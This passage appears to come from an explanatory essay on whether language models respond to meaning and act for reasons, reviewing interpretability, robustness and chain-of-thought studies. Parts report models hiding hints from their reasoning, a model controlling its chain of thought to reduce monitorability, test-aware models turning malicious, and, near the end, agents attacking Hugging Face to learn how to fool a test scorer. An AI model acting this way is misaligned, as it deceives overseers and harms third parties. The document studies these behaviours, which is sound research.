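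These are only readings, so Gurnee and colleagues also intervened. When they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, it normally said "Soccer". After they swapped the strengths of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in its activations, leaving the rest unchanged, it said "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials, excluding items that were already among the ten most likely.

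The swaps would mean less if any vector associated with rugby had worked equally well, so Gurnee and colleagues tested this. They recorded the model's activations as it prepared to describe a concept and subtracted the average for other concepts. They then divided the result into a part that a few lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, succeeded in 5 per cent. This effect disappeared when they prevented the remainder from influencing the lens vectors in later layers.

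These results are strong evidence about vehicles but weaker evidence about content, partly because of how the lens works. The lens finds directions by their effects on the model's words, so we should expect some link between those directions and what the model says, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. It also has one vector per token, not one per meaning. "Orange" has the same vector whether the model is dealing with fruit or paint, and only the words that appear beside it, such as "lemon", suggest which.

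According to Anthropic, once the state for "France" is active, the model can use it to answer questions about the country's capital, currency or continent. A state with so many uses comes closer to what Potter and Mitchell call semantic meaning than the robot's *h* does.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage set in the past and asked it to predict the next word. It chose a suitable past-tense continuation, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When they asked instead when the events took place, "past" appeared in the lens while the model was reading the same passage. So the model can act on the tense of a text without the kind of state it would use to report it. Anthropic adds that when researchers blocked these reportable states, the model still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts, but lost its more complex abilities.

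### Errors that go together

A system's mistakes can also be evidence that its internal states have content. If a state means "France" and the model is in that state when the conversation is about Japan, the model should give the capital as Paris, the currency as the euro and the continent as Europe. These answers are wrong, but they would all be right if the conversation were about France. A fault that merely disrupted the model's calculations would be unlikely to produce such a consistent set of mistakes.

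Othello-GPT passes a version of this test. After an edit, its predictions can be illegal on the real board but legal on the board that the edited state describes. Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar result from tests of a model's honesty and safety. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens, as if the model had recognised that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the corresponding states, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before. The natural explanation is that it had behaved well because it took the situation to be unreal.

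A complete description of the weights and activations would predict the same errors without mentioning France or fiction. But the description in terms of content is far shorter, and it predicts answers to questions that nobody has yet asked. As with the robot's threshold, this is a good reason to prefer it as an explanation. These experiments still do not separate the state's meaning from its form, because in each case researchers introduced or removed the error by changing activations. To vary the meaning while leaving the state alone, they would have to change something outside the network, such as the facts that its training data described.

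## Experiments on whether language models respond to meaning or form

Editing a network's activations changes the form of a state along with its content. Researchers can instead change the text that the network receives. A *paraphrase test* changes the wording of a question but keeps its meaning, so a model that responds to meaning should give the same answer. A *contrast test* changes the meaning while keeping the wording as similar as possible, so the model's answer should change.

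Neither test is strong evidence alone, because a program that answers "7" to every question passes every paraphrase test, and one that picks a new answer at random whenever a letter changes passes most contrast tests. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) makes both kinds of change to school mathematics problems in several languages. As a check on the materials, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each problem, a paraphrase of it and a version with different numbers. Its answers to the original and the paraphrase often agreed more than 95 per cent of the time, and its answer reliably changed when the numbers did.

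### The form of a text and the form of a state

The form of a text consists of its words, spelling and grammar. The criterion for agency concerns the form of internal states, and results about texts only partly apply to those. If a model answers 9 to "What is half of 18?" but 8 to "What is 18 divided by two?", the wording must have caused a difference in its internal states that affected the answer, because the questions mean the same thing.

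If the model answers 9 both times, we learn less, because its states may have become alike in an early layer, or they may have stayed different until the end and produced the same answer through different computations. Patching can help show which happened. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) combines behavioural and internal evidence in this way. It uses 677 pairs of mathematics problems, 341 with new names for the characters and 336 with numbers in another format, such as "60 percent" for "60%". A pair counts as a "flip" if a model solves the original but not the variant, and the researchers then look inside the model for the cause.

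A contrast test also has to change the text. Travellers in two towns who type "Is the bridge here open today?" are asking about different bridges, but a model that receives only those words will respond the same way to both, like the two warehouse robots with identical weights. Experiments with text can therefore show that a model ignores differences in wording and responds to differences in meaning that leave some trace in the text, but not that content has any effect beyond that of the form of the model's states.

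These experiments are better at finding failures. If wording and meaning favour different answers and a model follows the wording, its answer did not depend on the meaning in that case.

### Sentence patterns that go with a subject

The question "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) report that a model answered "France" both to this question and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar grammatical pattern but makes no sense. They suspected that models learn to associate such patterns with topics and use the patterns as shortcuts.

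To test this, they *fine-tuned* OLMo-2, a family of open language models, which means they trained the finished models further on a smaller set of data. Each of the 21,606 examples linked two things, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre, and each type of link had its own grammatical pattern. They deliberately used vague wording, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so that the words gave no clue to the topic.

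They then tested the models on several versions of each sentence. In one condition the sentence had the pattern that had gone with its subject in training, and in the other it had a pattern from a different subject. These are the shares of correct answers for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters:

| Version of the sentence | Subject's own pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|
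| Same words as in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms, which reverse the meaning | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words of the same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new pattern | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The model does badly on the top row, which works as a paraphrase test because the two vague sentences mean nearly the same thing. It also fails the contrast test provided by the antonyms, since it completes the pair just as often when the sentence means the opposite.

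Despite the example about Paris, the model was relying on more than parts of speech. If the grammatical pattern alone had produced the answers, random words in the same pattern should have worked too, but accuracy fell to 0.13. The training data also made the model unusually likely to learn the shortcut, because pattern and subject always occurred together and no example required the model to tell a sentence from its opposite. The experiment shows that a model can learn to depend on form in this way, but not how often models do.

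Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in existing models, using instructions from a public training set. They counted a pattern as familiar for an example if the model had answered correctly with it, and unfamiliar otherwise. When they replaced words in sentiment-classification instructions with synonyms, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 0.85 on familiar patterns and 0.48 on unfamiliar ones, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. But an instruction that confuses a model will probably still confuse it after a few words are replaced with synonyms, so some of this gap would appear whatever caused the original mistakes. They also call the GPT-4o result speculative, since they could not confirm that the model had trained on those instructions, and they did not test models trained to reason at length.

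Research has found that sentence patterns can affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. When they do, the danger of the request is at best part of the reason for a refusal.

### Renamed and renumbered problems

Developers have long compared language models on GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. A model might do well on it because the problems were in its training data. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Changing the names resembles paraphrasing, since the calculation stays the same. New numbers change the correct answer, so they provide a contrast test that a memorised answer would fail.

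Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models. Scores varied even when only the names changed, and varied more when the numbers changed. When both changed, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 fell from 42 to 30.5 per cent and Gemma2-9b from 87 to 79.1, but GPT-4o fell only from 95 to 94.9. The researchers suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

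Accuracy fell much more when the researchers added a clause that makes no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On problems like this, the small model Phi-3-mini scored 18 per cent and o1-preview, the best of the 25 models, scored 77.4 per cent.

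A pupil might also subtract the small kiwis, assuming that their size was mentioned for a reason, so the mistake could come from a guess about what the questioner wants rather than just from a link between "smaller" and subtraction. Another example from the paper is harder to explain this way. The model is given the present prices of some school supplies, told that prices were 10 per cent lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now. o1-preview reduced every price by 10 per cent.

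The evidence from new names and numbers is weaker than it first looked. Phi-3-mini fell from 85 to 80.7 per cent, but a score of 85 out of 100 has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a different sample of 100 questions could easily have moved it that far. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and allowed each question to have its own difficulty. Their fuller analysis has this form:

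log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* × *variant* + *c* × *number load* + *difficulty of the question*

Here *variant* is 1 for a renamed and renumbered problem and 0 for an original. The *number load* is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the problem, so a problem with the numbers 10 and 1,000 has a load of 1 + 3 = 4. If *b* is reliably below zero, the variants are harder for the model even after adjusting for number load.

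The variants made a statistically significant difference to only eight of the 20 models when the analysis left out number load. The variants contained larger numbers than the original problems, and adding a term for number load removed the effect in four of the eight. Phi-2 did worse on the variants when it had to calculate in words, but not when it could write a program to do the arithmetic, so the larger numbers probably caused the drop. For two models, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than that they were repeating learned patterns.

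An effect can be real without being statistically significant, and 100 original questions are too few to detect a small one. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under a rival test, although they doubt more statistical testing would add much to their main point. The reanalysis does show that no single conclusion applies to all the models.

The scoring rule can also make the effect look bigger. *VAR-MATH* (2025) varies the numbers in competition problems. On one set, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B scored 41.5 per cent on the original problems. It scored 39 per cent when partial credit was available, and 23.9 per cent under a strict rule that gives credit only for solving every version of a problem. Strict scoring lowers the result even for a model that finds every version equally hard. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of solving each of five versions, and its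 mistakes are independent, it will solve all five only 33 per cent of the time.

### Newer models and impossible premises

Newer models lose little accuracy from changes of this kind. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, an inexpensive Anthropic model, 1,000 pairs of original and altered GSM-Symbolic problems. Its accuracy fell from 97.9 to 96.6 per cent. It solved only the original problem in 18 pairs and only the altered one in five. Asking it to write a program did not reduce the drop, which was then 1.7 points instead of 1.3. However, the altered problems have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

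Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, used harder competition problems and stranger changes. They spelled words backwards, mixed the words of two problems together, or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid, and they always explained how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro coped well. Some open-weight models lost up to 54 per cent of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored badly, but largely because it refused many of the altered prompts, which counted as wrong answers. These changes preserve the meaning, but a model has to decode the text before it can solve the problem, so a failure may show only that it is poor at decoding, as a person might be at reading mirror writing.

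A wider set of tests gave less favorable results. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 4,473 variants of the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic and tested four models on them. Paraphrases, however, lowered scores only slightly. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.980 on the originals and 0.965 on the paraphrases, with more weight given to paraphrases that changed the text most. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.943 and 0.917.

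Golsefid also changed some problems so that they had no answer, which a model should point out. When essential information was missing, the models did so at least 92 per cent of the time. When the problem contained an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini pointed it out in only 7 to 8 per cent of cases, and otherwise did the arithmetic and gave a number. Phi4-mini, the smallest and generally the weakest of the four, pointed out the impossible premise 47 per cent of the time.

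The prompt told the models to return a number, but they still objected when information was missing, so that instruction may not fully explain why they answered the impossible problems. The difference may be that a missing number prevents the calculation, while an impossible situation does not. If someone has eight eggs and eats 12, subtraction still gives an answer. The three models seem to have checked that they could do the calculation without checking that the story was possible. A second language model judged the replies, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the gap is too large for small judging errors to explain.

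So o4-mini passes most paraphrase tests but fails an important contrast test. Paraphrase tests alone would overstate how much its answers depend on what the problems mean.

### A preference that passes through numbers

Other experiments change a model's training data instead of the question it receives. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a language model can pass a trait to a related model through data that has nothing to do with the trait, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite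 animal, it may say "cat" far more often than before.

The lists contain only numbers, so their meaning cannot explain the student's new preference. The preference must come from some statistical trace that the teacher's instruction left in the digits the teacher produced.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. Cloud and colleagues had fine-tuned their open models with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights *W*₀ fixed and adds a small adjustment:

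*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

The matrices *B* and *A* hold the numbers learned in training, α controls the size of the adjustment, and the *rank* *r* limits how complex the adjustment can be. The transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. They could not check the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect, because OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning procedure.

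The transfer also depended on a short instruction at the start of the prompt that gives the student's name. This table shows the percentage of replies that mentioned wolves after the student was fine-tuned on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 8.9 per cent.

| Name in the instruction during training | Rank | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no instruction | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
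|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 32 | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| ChatGPT | 8 | 0.9 | 13.0 | 97.9 |

A model's name has no bearing on whether wolves are good animals, so this looks like an extreme dependence on form. But the kind of instruction also mattered. The figure reached 75.8 per cent when the instruction named Claude in both training and testing, but stayed at or below 14 per cent when the instruction was a paragraph of nonsense or contained no name. Perhaps training attaches the preference to a named character, and the student then answers as that character would. If so, the meaning of the instruction plays some part. These figures are for wolves, and the effect was stronger or weaker for other animals.

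The experiment counts more against the claim that content explains how a network got its wiring than against the claim that content explains what the network does now. If a man developed a craving for salt after a head injury, he would still go to the shop because he wanted salt, even though no fact about salt explains the craving. Similarly, the student's state for "wolf" may have got its content from earlier training on texts about wolves. The lists of numbers then made that state more influential, for reasons unrelated to wolves.

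### The same code for a different purpose

A second fine-tuning experiment seems to support the view that models respond to meaning. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes it, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on replies containing computer code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful replies to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not arise when the training replies contained secure code, or insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose, such as a class on security.

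The educational version is the important control because, if flawed code were harmful to a model in itself, it should have had the same effect regardless of who asked for it and why. A natural explanation is that the model responded to the code's apparent purpose and learned to behave more like whoever would write such a reply. Giving someone flawed code without warning looks malicious, while giving it to a teacher who asks for it looks helpful.

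But the purpose reached the model only through the words of the request, and fine-tuning can tie a new behaviour to particular words in the prompt, as in the results about wolves. The models trained on educational requests might have learned to misbehave only when similar words appear, which ordinary questions would not reveal. Researchers could test this by asking those models unrelated questions in a prompt that mentions a class. They could also express the educational purpose in many ways during training, or put words like "class" and "teacher" into requests with no such purpose. If only the purpose mattered, changing the words without changing the purpose should not affect the results.

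### When a good reasoner ignores the subject

Sensitivity to content counts as a success in most of these experiments, but it can be a mistake in judging whether an argument is logically valid. For example, the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that does not follow from its premises. Replacing "roses" with "cats" keeps the premises true but makes the conclusion false. People often accept invalid arguments because they already believe the conclusion, and reject valid ones because they don't.

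*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compares models with people on three kinds of problem. The first is judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the second is judging whether an argument like the one about roses is valid. The third is the Wason selection task, which involves choosing which cards to turn over to check a rule. For example, the rule might be that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the cards might show A, K, 4 and 7. The right choice is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4. On all three, both people and models answered more accurately when the subject matter supported the correct inference.

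The better reasoner here follows form, but this is consistent with the criterion because *logical* form differs from the form of a text. "Every flower needs water" and "there is no flower that can do without water" have very different wording but support the same inferences. To recognise this, a reasoner has to respond to the meanings of words like "every" and "no". It has to ignore the argument's subject matter, but not its meaning. A machine can check validity by matching shapes, as Fodor pointed out, but only after something has translated ordinary sentences into symbols whose shapes reflect their logical roles.

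The criterion therefore needs to specify *relevant* content. Whether roses are flowers is relevant if someone asks whether the conclusion is true, but not if they ask whether it follows from the premises. A system that responds to irrelevant content is still responding to content, so its mistake is stronger evidence of poor reasoning than of a lack of agency.

For the same reason, these mistakes are some evidence that models respond to more than sentence structure, because the structure stays the same while the subject changes. The evidence is not conclusive, since "roses are flowers" is a familiar string of words as well as a believable claim, and a model might favour it because the words are familiar. A better test would use conclusions that everyone believes but hardly anyone writes down, such as "no teapot is a bishop".

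### How much dependence on form to allow

People also respond to wording. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Most preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 people to a gamble with the same average result. When the experimenters instead said that 400 people would die under the first programme, most preferred the gamble. The two descriptions are equivalent, so if agency required responding only to meaning, these participants would not be agents.

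Some sensitivity to framing is reasonable, because a speaker's choice of words can carry information. A doctor who describes a treatment by its survival rate may be hinting that the treatment is a good one. This doesn't justify every framing effect, but it is implausible that agency requires never being swayed by wording alone.

A more workable standard compares the effect of meaning with the effect of wording. Suppose a model refuses 90 out of 100 dangerous requests, 80 after someone paraphrases them, and 10 out of 100 harmless requests that use similar vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. Danger then changes the refusal rate by 80 percentage points, and wording changes it by 10. If the model refused 85 of the harmless requests instead, danger would change the rate by only five points, and the vocabulary would explain most of the refusals. No obvious line separates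 these cases, which fits Potter and Mitchell's view that the conditions for agency come in degrees.

The result can also vary by topic within the same model. A model might respond to the meaning of a question about prices but to the vocabulary of a question about chemicals. An average over both would not accurately describe how it responds to either topic, so the comparison has to use cases close to the behaviour in question.

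Whether the system can correct itself also matters. Someone who sees both descriptions of the disease programme together can recognise that they are equivalent and reconsider her choice. Researchers could put both wordings of a problem into one prompt and check whether a model notices that its answers should agree. A model that does this reliably has a way to limit its dependence on form, even if it sometimes answers differently when given each wording separately.

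The same failure rate may not justify the same conclusion about a person and a model. Nobody concludes from framing effects that people never act on their beliefs, because so much other evidence shows that they do. For a language model, tests of wording and meaning are a large part of the evidence, so a similar failure rate leaves more doubt about whether the model responds to meaning.

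## When a trained model can be said to act for a reason

When we say a model refused a request because the request was dangerous, we give the danger as the model's motivating reason. But many causes of an act are not reasons for it. Philosophers first distinguished causes from reasons in human actions, where the difference is easiest to see.

### Reasons and other causes

Suppose gas is leaking into an office, and a clerk who has not noticed goes outside to smoke. The leak is a *justifying reason* for him to leave, since it counts in favour of leaving whether or not he knows about it. His motivating reason is that he wants a cigarette. If he had slipped on a wet floor and slid out through the door, the water would have caused him to leave, but it would not have been a reason for leaving.

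A motivating reason can rest on a mistake. A woman who walks to the kitchen for bread has a motivating reason even if her son has eaten the last slice. We can learn whether her walk was worthwhile by looking in the kitchen, but to find her motivating reason we have to know what caused her to walk there.

In the 1950s, many philosophers thought that giving someone's reason makes sense of what she did without naming a cause. Donald Davidson argued against this in 1963. A man who visits his rich aunt may be fond of her and also hope to inherit her money. Either would make sense of the visit, but he might have gone only because of the money. Davidson concluded that "because" marks a causal link here, meaning that the hope brought about the visit and the fondness did not. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes has to find some other difference between the reason he acted on and the one he had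 but didn't act on.

Davidson later gave an example in which causation is not enough. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he lets go. His wish causes him to let go, and letting go satisfies the wish, but he does not let go for that reason, or even intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain* because the wish causes the act in the wrong way.

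The same thing could happen in a machine. Suppose *h* means that the battery is low, and a high *h* makes the warehouse robot repeat its calculations until its chip overheats. The heat causes a fault that turns the wheels left, where the dock happens to be. A state that means "the battery is low" has then sent the robot to its dock, but only by accident.

Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what the right route is. But a consideration that is someone's reason guides the act as well as setting it off, so we can partly identify the route by asking what would have happened if a different act had served the wish. Suppose the climber could have dropped his companion only by pulling a cord. If he had meant to do it, he would have pulled the cord, but if he was merely unnerved, he would still have opened his hand. The overheated robot would likewise turn left even if someone had moved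 the dock to the right.

### A test with four parts

These examples suggest four things to check before saying that a model did something for a particular reason:

1. The model represents the consideration.
2. Changing the consideration changes what the model does.
3. The change is the one that the consideration supports.
4. These results hold across different wordings.

Probes and patching can help with the first part. The third part is needed because a model that switched to a random answer would satisfy the second. The third part also excludes the climber, as long as the tests include situations in which a different act would serve his wish. The fourth part separates the consideration from the words that usually express it.

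Consider an invented case. A user gives a model a list of three similar hotels and asks which one to book. The model recommends the Alba "for its price". A researcher then varies the list and the request:

| What the researcher changes | List | Choice that price supports | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Alba €90, Bristol €120, Corona €150 | Alba | Alba |
| Swaps two prices | Alba €150, Bristol €120, Corona €90 | Corona | Alba |
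| Reverses the order | Corona €150, Bristol €120, Alba €90 | Alba | Corona |
| Rewords the request | Alba €90, Bristol €120, Corona €150 | Alba | Alba |

The model gives the same explanation every time, but it always chooses the first hotel on the list. It passes the first part of the test because it correctly identifies the cheapest hotel when the researcher asks, but it fails the second part because swapping the prices doesn't change its choice. In the original case, the low price is a good justifying reason for booking the Alba, so the user gets sound advice and has no cause to suspect the explanation.

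The order of the list causes the choice, but it might also be a reason for it. Many booking sites put their best offers first, and a traveller who knows this could sensibly choose the first hotel. The researcher could test whether the model is choosing for a similar reason by telling it that the list is in random order. If the model still chooses the first hotel, the order is probably a cause of the choice but not a reason for it.

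Real models may well fall between the extremes. Suppose another model chooses the first hotel unless a different one is at least €40 cheaper. It would pass every test in the table, but it would choose a €100 hotel over a €90 one if the €100 hotel came first. Price is its reason for rejecting a much more expensive hotel, but not for choosing between two that cost nearly the same. We therefore often have to specify which alternative a model rejected to say what its reason was.

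### What models say about their reasons

Researchers have run similar tests on the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it correctly describes what led to the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found a real counterpart to the hotel list. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), they influenced models' answers by reordering the options in multiple-choice questions or suggesting a wrong answer, but the stated reasoning showed no corresponding change.

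A chain of thought can also fail by having no influence on the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by putting mistakes into a model's written reasoning and checking whether its answer changed. The models' answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and only slightly in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

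Those experiments came before *reasoning models*, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. In 2025, Anthropic tested two of these models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model switches to the answer a hint suggests, the hint has made a difference, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning rewarded the use of hints, it became more common, but the chains of thought mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

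Reasoning models may still be an improvement. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that three reasoning models described the cues that influenced their answers much more reliably than any non-reasoning model tested, including GPT-4o. In Young's tests, 12 open-weight models acknowledged hints at rates ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 35.5 per cent for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer.

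Many systems show users only the final answer and not the chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which one of the same 12 models gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. Words related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not the final answer in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both in 32.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case, with such words in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 answers.

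These percentages come from a search for keywords such as "professor", "pattern" and "source", which can appear in a long text for other reasons. A model might also mention a hint without giving it as a reason, for example by noting a professor's opinion and then claiming to have worked out the answer independently. Some of the 10,506 answers may be mistakes that the model would have made without a hint. The gap between chain of thought and answer is too large for these problems to fully explain, but the exact figures depend on the method. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

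Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on standard benchmarks. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter. Reasoning models were more faithful overall, but not entirely.

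People can be wrong about their reasons too. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining the choice. As with framing effects, this hardly shows that people never act for reasons. A false explanation counts against the stated reason in that case, but the person or model may have had another reason or none.

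A chain of thought is less useful as evidence if a model can control what goes into it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. The tests are therefore better evidence of what the model can do under instruction than of how it reasons for ordinary users.

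### Reading beliefs and desires from a network's internals

If a model's own account is unreliable, researchers could try to find its reasons in its internal states. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes looking for *propositional attitudes*. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the Alba is cheap, and an attitude is a way of relating to it, such as believing it or wanting it to be true.

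Chalmers thinks that finding which concepts are active in a network is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Even identifying the whole proposition doesn't settle the model's attitude toward it. A model that represents a war as having started might believe that it has, or might have a war as its goal. In the hotel case, a state representing "low price" could be part of a goal of saving the user money, or just part of a record of what is on the list.

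The long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then the judgement that a queen move will probably win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. Chalmers also suggests *reason logging*, which would add a link wherever one attitude substantially contributes to producing another. A reason log for the model that always picks the first hotel would contain the judgement that the Alba is cheap and the decision to recommend it, but no link between them.

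No existing method comes close to producing such a log. Probes need examples with known answers, which are easy to find for the position of a disc in Othello but much harder for most things a model might believe. Probes also work better for belief-like states than for goals. Chalmers describes recent work that first finds the names and countries in a model's activations and then finds which belong together, recovering propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". This method goes beyond single concepts, but it works only for kinds of proposition that researchers chose in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations down into millions of features without researchers having to choose what to look for. Many of these features seem to correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but few seem to correspond to complete propositions.

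Chalmers argues that researchers can look for *generalised* attitudes in a network even if, as a sceptic might object, it has no beliefs or desires. These attitudes do not require a mind, and even a thermostat has a goal in this sense. Researchers can therefore pursue the project without settling whether a model has reasons in the full sense. Chalmers also answers the objection that the algorithm already explains everything a network does, arguing that we could use the algorithm to predict an action without learning why the system performed it.

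Even a complete reason log might not rule out deviant causal chains. In Davidson's example, the climber never decides to let go, so the log would contain a wish and a movement with no decision in between. But suppose he does decide to let go, and the decision frightens him so much that his hand slips before he can carry it out. The log would then contain the wish, the decision and the movement, each linked to the next, just as it would for a deliberate act. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would also need to know whether the decision guided the movement, which they could check by changing the situation, as in the third part of the test.

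### The apparent motive in the Hugging Face incident

Questions about a model's reasons have already come up in a real investigation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and that stealing solutions was a lesser motive.

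Part of the evidence comes from the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. The investigators had an AI model tag each agent's apparent motives, allowing several for each agent:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
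| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol tagged the agents' motives. When it had to pick a primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR warns that the two were often hard to separate, because an agent could seek records of other attempts to learn about the scorer. The investigators also lacked time to check the tags carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, some of which also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

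The agents' circumstances provide further evidence. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a solution. They had also worked out the answers the scorer expected, but believed it would check the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained improperly. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Their false belief explains why they kept looking for ways to fool the scorer, much as Alice's false belief about the cancelled bus explains why she waits at the stop.

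This attribution does well on the first part of the test, since the agents wrote about the scorer at length. Their behaviour also fits the second and third parts, but nobody has tested those by changing what the agents believe about the scorer. If METR's explanation is right, most similar agents would submit their final answer and lose interest in Hugging Face if told that the scorer looked only at that answer. The investigators could not run this experiment on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it.

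Other studies have found low rates of faithfulness in chains of thought, which is a reason for caution about motives inferred from them. Here, though, the agents showed great interest in altering the records of their actions but little in disguising their reasoning, which they seemed to think the scorer would not read. That makes deliberate disguise less likely, although a chain of thought can be wrong without any attempt to deceive. METR also reports that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful. Saying that "they wanted to understand the scorer" may therefore make some agents' motives sound more definite than they were.

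### Whether the objective is the model's own

Even if a consideration guides what a model does, it might serve an aim that someone else gave the model. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, raises this issue about deception, starting with a system that has no aims. One coin flip determines whether the system trades on inside information, and a second determines whether it admits doing so. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, which looks like a cover-up, but the denial doesn't depend on whether it traded.

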